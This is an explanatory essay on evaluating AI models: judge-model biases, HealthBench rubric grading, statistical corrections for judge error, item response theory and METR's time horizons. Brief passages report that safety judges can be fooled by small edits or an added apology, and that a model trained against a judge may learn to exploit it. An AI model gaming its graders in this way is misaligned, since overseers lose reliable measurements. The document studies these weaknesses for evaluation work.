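In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested for three biases in judge models that are now long obsolete. To test for position bias, they showed each pair of answers twice and swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. To test for length bias, they took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time. They also checked whether models favoured their own answers.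 GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25 percent higher, but the data were too limited to prove favouritism.

Evaluators can deal with position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a tie when the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of judgments. Length bias is harder to correct, as it was with Arena's votes. HealthBench Professional, a recent medical benchmark, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

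A judge from another company can still favour models related to it. Chehbouni and colleagues describe 2025 research on "preference leakage", in which a judge favours a model trained on the judge's outputs or on those of a closely related model. The bias grew with the similarity between the two models.

Other recent studies measured judges' total error without separating it by cause. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80 percent. Messing (2026) compared judge models with human votes on 4,676 Arena matches. In matches with a winner, a single judge agreed with the voter 68 percent of the time when it compared the replies directly, and 67 percent when it rated each reply from 1 to 5. Some of the disagreement comes from the voters, who would not always agree with one another.

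### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known example of rubric grading by a judge model. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the tested model has to write the next reply in each. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion has a number of points, which is positive for something a reply should do and negative for an error or a danger. The score for a conversation is

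score = points for the criteria that the reply meets / total of all positive points

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the benchmark for UK AISI's Inspect software, gives a simplified scoring example. A woman with diabetes is about to start insulin but is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why patients need insulin, 7 for explaining how to monitor safely, 6 for addressing the fear of needles and 4 for telling her to check doses with her doctor. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that ignores the fear of needles and invents clinical information, but is otherwise good, gets 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 of 22 possible points, or 0.36.

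The judge receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, so grading this reply takes six calls. A single conversation can have a negative score, but the software limits the overall average to between 0 and 1.

To check the judge, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' using a statistic called macro-F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met",

F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

where a is the number of cases in which both graders give that verdict and b is the number in which only one of them does. Macro-F1 is the average of the two values, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The two doctors who earlier agreed on 85 passes and 5 failures out of 100 summaries have F1 values of 0.94 and 0.50, and a macro-F1 of 0.72.

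OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model from Google, and got 0.698. The physicians scored 0.672 against one another. Both graders therefore agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would, but physicians disagree so often that this is not a demanding standard.

These tests also covered only HealthBench's 34 "consensus" criteria, which describe general behaviour and apply to many conversations, and not the thousands of criteria that each apply to one conversation. Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria but more lenient on the conversation-specific ones, so subtracting a constant cannot make the two graders' scores comparable. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same grader scored them.

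Inspect Evals replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini and obtained different scores:

| Model | Published score | Score with GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.387 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.398 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.466 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.505 |

The weaker models scored higher than before and the stronger ones lower. A judge that passes more bad answers and fails more good ones would produce this pattern. But every new score except the first comes from only 250 conversations and has a standard error of about 0.02, and the version of Gemini was different.

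Rubrics can also have problems that no judge can fix. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench does not explain why some criteria are worth more than others or link the criteria to medical evidence. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored only 0.13 on HealthBench. Their replies may have been shorter than the models' replies, which would lower their scores because 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness. A low score on HealthBench is therefore weak evidence that a reply is bad medical advice.

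OpenAI has since published more benchmarks of this kind. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

Other researchers have adapted the original to particular countries. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) rewrote 79 consultations and their criteria for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, guidelines and medicines. One criterion about a cough syrup needed new logic, because changing only the drug's name would have penalized a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. Using the adapted version instead of a plain translation changed the verdict on 17.7 percent of the modified criteria, while regrading the same answers changed 7.3 percent. The two versions still ranked 18 models similarly,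 so comparing the rankings would not have revealed the many wrong verdicts. Two physicians who graded the same answers agreed on 75.6 percent of verdicts.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. If the model's true rate of correct outputs is θ, the judge passes some correct outputs and some incorrect ones:

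observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

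The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge passes 60 percent of model A's outputs and 56 percent of model B's. On A's outputs, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. On B's, both are 0.9. The true rates are

A: (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.6 = 50 percent

B: (0.56 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.46 / 0.8 = 57.5 percent

The judge's raw scores put model A 4 points ahead of model B, but B is actually better by 7.5 points. Of 1,000 outputs from A, 500 are correct. The judge passes 450 of those and 150 of the 500 incorrect ones, so it scores A at 60% when its true accuracy is 50%. The judge could overrate A relative to B if A's mistakes are fluent and plausible while B's are easy to spot.

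Given the judge's accuracy on A's outputs, the raw score is too high when fewer than 75 percent of the outputs are actually correct and too low when more than 75 percent are. At 75 percent, the two kinds of error cancel.

### A small sample of human labels

Evaluators do not know a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance. They estimate both by having people label a sample of outputs that the judge has also graded. These estimates are uncertain, and the interval for the corrected score has to include that uncertainty:

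SE² = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n outputs, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The sample contains m₁ outputs that people labelled correct and m₀ that they labelled incorrect. The denominator matters most because q₀ + q₁ − 1 is close to zero when the judge is only slightly better than chance, which makes the interval very wide.

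Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs from each model, and people label 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs from each. The 95 percent interval for A's corrected score is then 50 ± 10 points. The ordinary interval around A's raw score is 60 ± 3, which excludes the true score. The corrected gap between the models is 7.5 ± 12 points, so this sample is too small to show that B is better. If the judge graded 10,000 outputs from each model, people would need to label about 210 correct and 210 incorrect outputs per model for the gap's interval to exclude zero.

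Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time. Evaluators can narrow the interval by labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of label contributes more uncertainty.

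Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts with the human average and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on the outputs that nobody labelled:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose people pass 52 percent of a random sample of model A's outputs. The judge passes 61 percent of the same sample and 60 percent of all of A's outputs. The sample seems slightly easier than the whole, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls from 52 to 51 percent. PPI++, a refined version of the method, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ should be close to zero, which leaves the human average almost unchanged.

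For model A, with 10,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, the formulas give these expected results:

| Method | Estimate, percent | 95 percent interval, points either side |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60 | 1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 50 | 6.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 50 | 9.1 |
| PPI++ | 50 | 5.5 |

In this example, the sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent for the correction to be more precise, even for a model that is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, met this requirement. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is an easier benchmark to judge.

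The sensitivity and specificity correction has an advantage when the labels come from an older sample. Suppose people labelled outputs from an earlier model that was right 75 percent of the time, and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on that model as on model A. The judge's errors would cancel out on that sample, so prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would leave A's raw score at 60 percent, while the correction would still give 50 percent.

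### When one set of labels serves several models

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ between models, so correcting one model's score with rates measured on another can make a comparison worse. In the example above, applying A's rates to B would give B a score of 43 percent and put A ahead by almost 7 points. The raw scores also wrongly put A ahead, but by only 4 points.

Fiedler found such a reversal in real data when comparing Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, using two judges. The study measured each judge's quality by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is also the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

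| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Favouritism towards related models cannot be the main reason, because Mistral Large showed a similar gap. In one comparison with shared labels, the corrected estimate put the weaker model ahead with high confidence.

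In simulations, Fiedler found that PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained reliable, while the shared correction could be more biased than the raw score. The paper recommends reporting J for every model and the difference in J between models. Even if the interval for that difference includes zero, sharing a correction may still be unsafe, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

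Using a judge still saves time when each model needs separate labels, though it saves less. If a doctor labels 200 summaries from each of the hospital's ten models, at six minutes per summary, the work takes 200 hours instead of 1,000.

### How much depends on the choice of judge

Even with a fixed set of outputs, a different judge or a differently worded grading prompt can change the score. Messing estimates these effects as part of what he calls total evaluation error. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

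Var = σ²_item/N + σ²_judge/M + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_item×judge/(N × M) + σ²_prompt×judge/(V × M) + repeat noise

where N is the number of items, M the number of judges and V the number of prompt wordings. The item×judge term is large when judges disagree about particular items, and the prompt×judge term when a new wording affects some judges more than others. More items reduce only the terms that contain N.

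Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 141 responses to 36 prompts. Three judges assessed the responses and rated 94 percent of them safe. Most of the variation came from borderline refusals.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge panel | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
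| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Prompt wording affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve judges together account for 73 percent of the variance. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the combined share of these terms ranged from 68 to 83 percent. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, differences between items accounted for about 80 percent of the variance.

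In the safety test and a test on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. The true uncertainty was therefore about two to three times what an evaluator would normally report.

Confidence intervals that account only for the choice of items become less trustworthy as items are added, because they narrow while the error from the choice of judge or prompt template stays the same. Suppose the choice of judge contributes an error of 2 points and the choice of items an error of 4. A 95 percent interval based on items alone then contains the true score 92 percent of the time, but only 62 percent of the time with 16 times as many items. In Messing's experiment with Arena data, coverage of the uncorrected interval fell to 78 percent at 2,000 matches, while coverage of the corrected interval stayed at 95 percent or above.

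The variance estimates also let an evaluator predict how much a new design would reduce the standard error, a step Messing calls a design study. On AILuminate, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 5 percent. Using fewer items and more judges would reduce the original error by 9 percent at no extra cost.

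Averaging also makes a leaderboard harder to exploit. If a developer submits 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score, Messing projects a gain of 41 rating points with one judge and one prompt, 10 with human voters, and 7 with three judges and five prompts. These figures assume 3,464 votes per model.

The exact shares are less certain than they look because three judges provide little information about how much judges vary in general, and 36 prompts are a small sample of a safety benchmark. Messing intends the interval to cover new judges and prompts, so it is too wide for an evaluator who cares only about one fixed panel. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid for the work. A small pilot with several judges and prompts is advisable because the largest source of error differs between tests.

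### Errors that a panel shares

Averaging judges reduces the errors on which they differ but leaves any bias they share. If three judges each overrate long answers by 5 points, so does their average. Even random errors cancel poorly when judges tend to make the same ones. If each judge has an error of 4 points and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of an average of M judges is

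4 × √(0.5 + 0.5/M)

A panel's error is 3.3 points with three judges and 2.8 with a hundred. If the judges' errors were independent, it would be 2.3 and 0.4. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* therefore measures how strongly judges' errors correlate before assessing whether a panel is worthwhile.

On Arena, averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human voters from 67.0 to 72.5 percent for 1-to-5 ratings, but only from 68.3 to 69.6 percent for direct comparisons. The remaining disagreement could come from noise in the votes or from bias the judges share, and Messing's variance estimates cannot distinguish between them. Judges that make the same mistake will agree with each other, as the untrained graders did when they all missed the drug interaction. Only an expert-labelled sample that includes such cases can reveal the mistake.

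### The case against judge models

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted judge models before checking whether they were valid. They challenge four common assumptions about judge models: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale well and save money.

Their most basic objection concerns the human labels. Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's, but those people may have had vague instructions or measured something else. In SummEval, for example, a popular set of human ratings of news summaries, annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Three later papers validated judge models against these ratings but gave the judges different tasks. One used a scale from 1 to 3 with its own definition of fluency, another used scales up to 100, and the third gave no definition. A high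 correlation in such a test does not show what the judge measured.

The second objection is that judges may not follow the criteria they are given. Studies that Chehbouni and colleagues cite found that judges often used their own interpretation of the criteria and confused separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge's explanation can make its verdict look reasonable without showing how it was reached. Verdicts can also be easy to manipulate. In one 2025 study of safety judges, small changes to harmful outputs made a judge classify up to 100 percent of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology to unsafe text could change the verdict.

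When developers use judge models in training as well as in testing, a model may learn to produce outputs that the judge scores highly, and its test score will rise even if people see no improvement. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judge models are generally cheaper than people, but warn about lost income for annotators and the energy that large judge models use. They compare the enthusiasm for judge models with that for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where the quality of the data later declined.

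Chehbouni and colleagues' review of the literature is selective, and most of its evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. It shows that a judge model's agreement with people in one study does not validate judge models in general, but not that every use is invalid. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves want evaluators to assess each use in context.

The case for judge models is strongest when people can apply the criteria consistently and the judge performs well on the same kind of output. Besides HealthBench, *EvidenceAgentBench* cites MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks on which a panel of judge models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 versus 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). For such tasks, human labels on each tested model's outputs can correct the judge's remaining errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,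 Evaluation and Science recommends considering prediction-powered inference and the use of several judges or rubrics. It also recommends keeping the judges' full outputs for others to inspect.

None of these methods can supply a correct label where people reasonably disagree about what counts as correct. Chehbouni and colleagues give hate speech as an example. Judge models tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing a varied group of annotators with a panel of models can hide a real difference of opinion. The corrections also fail if a model has learned to exploit the judge after people labelled the sample, because the judge's old error rates no longer apply. An evaluator who suspects this needs fresh human labels for the new model's outputs.

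## How can a score be turned into a statement about ability?

Suppose models A and B each answer 74 of 100 items correctly. Model A fails the 26 hardest items, while model B fails 26 items scattered across the test, including some that nearly every other model gets right. A hospital might worry more about B's mistakes on easy items, and the two models will probably perform differently on a harder test. The score does not show how hard the items were, which failures matter or what would happen on other tasks. Statistical models of ability can supply some of this information, but someone has to read the failures to find out what went wrong.

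### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and puts both on the same scale. In its one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. NIST's mixed models use the same equation. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

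P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The table gives the chances for a model of ability 1. The middle column, where a = 1, is the same as the one-parameter version.

| Item difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 2% |

For multiple-choice items, a third parameter can set a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for guessing. With four options, this raises the chance of answering the hardest item correctly when a = 1 from 12 to 34 percent.

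Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so software starts from rough guesses and adjusts them all until they make the recorded answers as probable as possible. As with Arena's ratings, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The estimates make it possible to predict scores on other items. If all 100 items in the opening example had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a score of 74 percent would correspond to an ability of about 1.05. A model with that ability should score about 28 percent on items of difficulty 2.

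The one-parameter version gives models A and B the same ability estimate, because only the number of correct answers affects the estimate when all models take the same items. In the two-parameter version, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so a correct answer to an item with a = 2 counts four times as much as one to an item with a = 0.5. An item's difficulty does not add to this weight. Model B gets a lower ability estimate than A only if the items it failed discriminate better than the ones A failed.

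### What the equations assume

Both versions assume that a single ability explains all of a model's answers. Suppose a test has 50 mathematics items and 50 law items, all equally difficult. Model C gets 45 mathematics items and 29 law items right, and model D does the reverse. Both score 74 percent overall and get the same ability estimate, and the equation uses it to predict 74 percent in each subject. Each model actually scores 90 percent in one subject and 58 percent in the other, so every prediction is 16 points off. Desai and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing shared and separate traits.

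The equations also assume that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one item does not affect the chance of success on another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* explains that, under this assumption, each item in the one-parameter version contributes information equal to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success, and the contributions add up. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. For 100 items at the model's own level, P is 0.5, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. If those items instead form ten clusters of ten, and the model always gets a whole cluster right or wrong, the standard error is 0.63.

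The outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results from METR's test of AI systems on tasks of different lengths. They found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent.

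### Fitting the equations to millions of answers

Older software for item response theory is slow and can break down on large benchmarks, particularly when all models pass an item or all fail it. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to fit the two-parameter version. At each step, the method replaces the error function with a quadratic that equals it at the current estimate and is never below it. Any change to the estimate that lowers the quadratic therefore also lowers the error function. The method updates the discriminations, difficulties and abilities in turn, and never lets a discrimination fall below zero.

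They applied it to 2,211 models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The largest, MMLU-Pro, involved 26.6 million answers. The program was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, and a standard package called mirt failed to produce estimates for four of the six benchmarks.

On 500 mathematics problems, the estimated difficulties generally rose with the levels people had assigned, with exceptions such as the easiest geometry problems. The ability rankings differed most from the accuracy rankings on benchmarks whose items varied most in discrimination. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B ranked substantially higher by ability than by accuracy on the MATH benchmark, and Qu and colleagues suggest that plain accuracy may underestimate it.

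That conclusion needs more evidence, because Qu and colleagues did not compare the two rankings with any outside measure of mathematical ability. The method also provides no error bounds yet, so a reader cannot tell whether a change of several places could be due to chance. Like the equations above, the method assumes a single ability, which they name as a limitation for varied benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro.

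### Does the ability only reflect size?

Factor analysis allows for several abilities. It treats a model's scores x on a set of tests as

x = Lf + e

where f contains a few hidden factors, L specifies how strongly each factor affects each test, and e is error specific to each test. Psychologists use this method on people, who have no equivalent of a language model's size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly every test, so a single factor that raises all the scores together fits the data well and may largely stand for size.

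*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Othniel Kearns, tests this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. A 2024 study had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Size explained only 47 percent of the variation in Kearns's factor and 25 percent in the earlier one, so Kearns's view that the factor is a proxy for size is too strong.

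Scaling laws have the opposite weakness. They predict a model's performance from its size or training compute, and a later version uses a few combinations of benchmark scores instead. These combinations usually come from principal component analysis, which has no error term. If a model loses 5 points on one benchmark because it formats its answers badly, the analysis counts the loss as a lack of capability and carries it into predictions for other benchmarks.

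Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences several hidden capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each test has its own error. The scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing. The analysis produced three main factors instead of one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. Kearns links them roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of many steps.

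The evidence for including size is weaker than the thesis suggests. Using the S-shaped curve without size gave almost the same three factors (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the dominant factor broke up because of the curve rather than the adjustment for size. Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. The new model did better than the scaling-law method on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average squared error was 1.16 compared with 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and a single task accounted for 70 percent of it. Both methods did much better than using size alone, which had an error of 3.56.

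### One index from many benchmarks

Item response theory can also treat whole benchmarks as items. Suppose model E scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark and model F scores 12 percent on a hard one. If the benchmarks have difficulties of −1 and 3, both models have an ability of 1, even though E would be far ahead in a table of averages. To estimate those difficulties, the evaluator needs scores from other models on both benchmarks.

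The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on this theory. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to any outside unit, but this also makes its scores harder to interpret. A high rank on the index also does not show that a model can do a particular job. Hong found that neither of the two leading models in November 2026 met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

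Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but a one-point rise on an index might be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. The best reply is that many uses need only the order of the models, which stretching the scale doesn't change. Claims about the speed of progress do depend on the units, because stretching the top of the scale can turn steady progress into acceleration.

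Such claims also depend on which tests the measure includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in those fields and have trained models heavily on them, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

### METR's time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability in human working time, a unit that people already understand. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. It suggests this is because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any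 single step.

The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that scores the result. METR timed software engineers on the tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. It then ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

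P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, as in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and β is 1, its 80 percent horizon is 3 hours and its 99 percent horizon is 7 minutes. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a company can hand over 12-hour jobs and expect them to be done. It also does not measure how long the model itself works, because that time is not part of the calculation.

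GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Progress has been faster in recent years.

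METR's 95 percent interval for the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6's success rate falls to 50 percent ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly two years of progress at the long-run rate. METR needs tasks that the model often fails to estimate this length, and it had few left. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human completion times for its longest tasks are more often estimated rather than measured.

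By June 2026 the test could no longer establish an upper bound on what a model could do, as METR (2026) found when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. In November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

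### Objections to the time horizon

METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, although they are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the intervals became 14 percent wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow. The growth rate could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

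A second problem is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve, rather than a straight line, to the relationship between time and difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on hidden task families better than the straight line did, especially for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

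Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they found that human time predicts difficulty well over METR's software tasks as a whole. Their plain ability estimates, once rescaled, almost matched METR's horizons. METR's published figures may therefore be better measures of ability than of time. The roughly straight relationship may not continue for tasks longer than the 30 hours the test covered.

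The link between how long a task takes humans and whether a model succeeds at it may not hold outside software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the plot as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although the plot is based on software tasks. When METR tried the same method on video understanding, human time was a poor predictor of success. Another group found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

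METR's November update partly answers this objection by including tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. These results support the critics' view that progress on automatically scored tasks does not carry over fully to other work.

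Forecasters also rely heavily on METR's test. In Costa's audit of evidence about AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from it. Those 52 results share the same tasks and scoring, so an error in either could affect all of them.

### Reading the failures

A score can be precise without helping a developer improve the system. Suppose 74 percent of 1,000 sampled discharge summaries from the hospital pass, with a 95 percent interval of 71 to 77 percent. The developer learns that about a quarter of summaries fail, but not why. An ability of 1.05 or a horizon of 12 hours has the same limitation.

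Error analysis means reading failures, sorting them by what went wrong and counting each kind. In an invented example, a doctor draws 100 of the 260 failed summaries at random. She compares each one with the original note and writes a sentence about the first mistake, since one mistake often causes others. She then groups the sentences into categories and looks for likely causes with a developer.

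| What went wrong | Failures | Likely cause or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A test result still to come is missing | 38 | The hospital's software drops the results table from the prompt |
| A dose is wrong | 21 | Add a program that compares doses with the note |
| The next appointment is missing | 17 | Ask for it explicitly in the instructions |
| The summary is acceptable | 14 | Correct the marking guideline and regrade |
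| The summary invents a fact | 10 | Try another model or add a check |

The largest group of failures doesn't reflect the model's ability, because the model never saw the missing results. Repairing the software could raise the pass rate by up to 10 points (38 percent of the 26 points lost). Another 14 failures are scoring errors, so the true pass rate is probably higher than 74 percent. The doctor should also read some of the summaries that passed, since the scorer may have missed faults in them.

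Deciding what to fix first takes more than the counts, because wrong doses are less common than missing test results but may harm more patients. The counts are also only estimates. With 38 cases in a sample of 100, the share among all failures could be from about 29 to 48 percent. A second doctor should also categorize some of the failures independently, because another reader might sort them differently.

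Item response theory can help evaluators decide which items to read. If an item's discrimination is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well on it, which may mean that its answer key is wrong or its wording is unclear. An easy item that a strong model fails is also worth checking, and model B in the opening example would have several such failures.

When evaluators of the most capable systems read outputs, they also learn things that the scores do not show. METR saw Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and saw it choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. A developer could act on either observation, for example by stating the measure of success in the prompt.

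Categorizing a failure does not prove its cause. To test the explanation for the missing results, the hospital can restore the table to the prompt and rerun the 38 notes, several times each because the outputs vary. If most of the new summaries include the results, the explanation was right, and the hospital can measure the new pass rate on notes it did not use in the analysis. If the results are still missing, the cause is something else, perhaps the instructions or the model.

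## How can evaluation be made cheap enough to repeat?

A hospital has to rerun its evaluation when it changes its prompt or when any developer releases a new model. Every way of making the score less uncertain costs more money, whether it is adding items, repeating answers, or using more prompts or judges. Some of these improve precision far more than others, and some ways of saving money change what the test measures.

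### What one run costs

The cost of an evaluation is mostly a product:

cost = models × items × prompts × answers × (price of an answer + judges × price of a verdict)

Suppose the hospital tests Claude Fable 5.2 on 200 notes, with three prompt wordings per note and five summaries for each wording, for a total of 3,000. Each summary uses 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so each summary costs 5.2 cents and all 3,000 cost $156.

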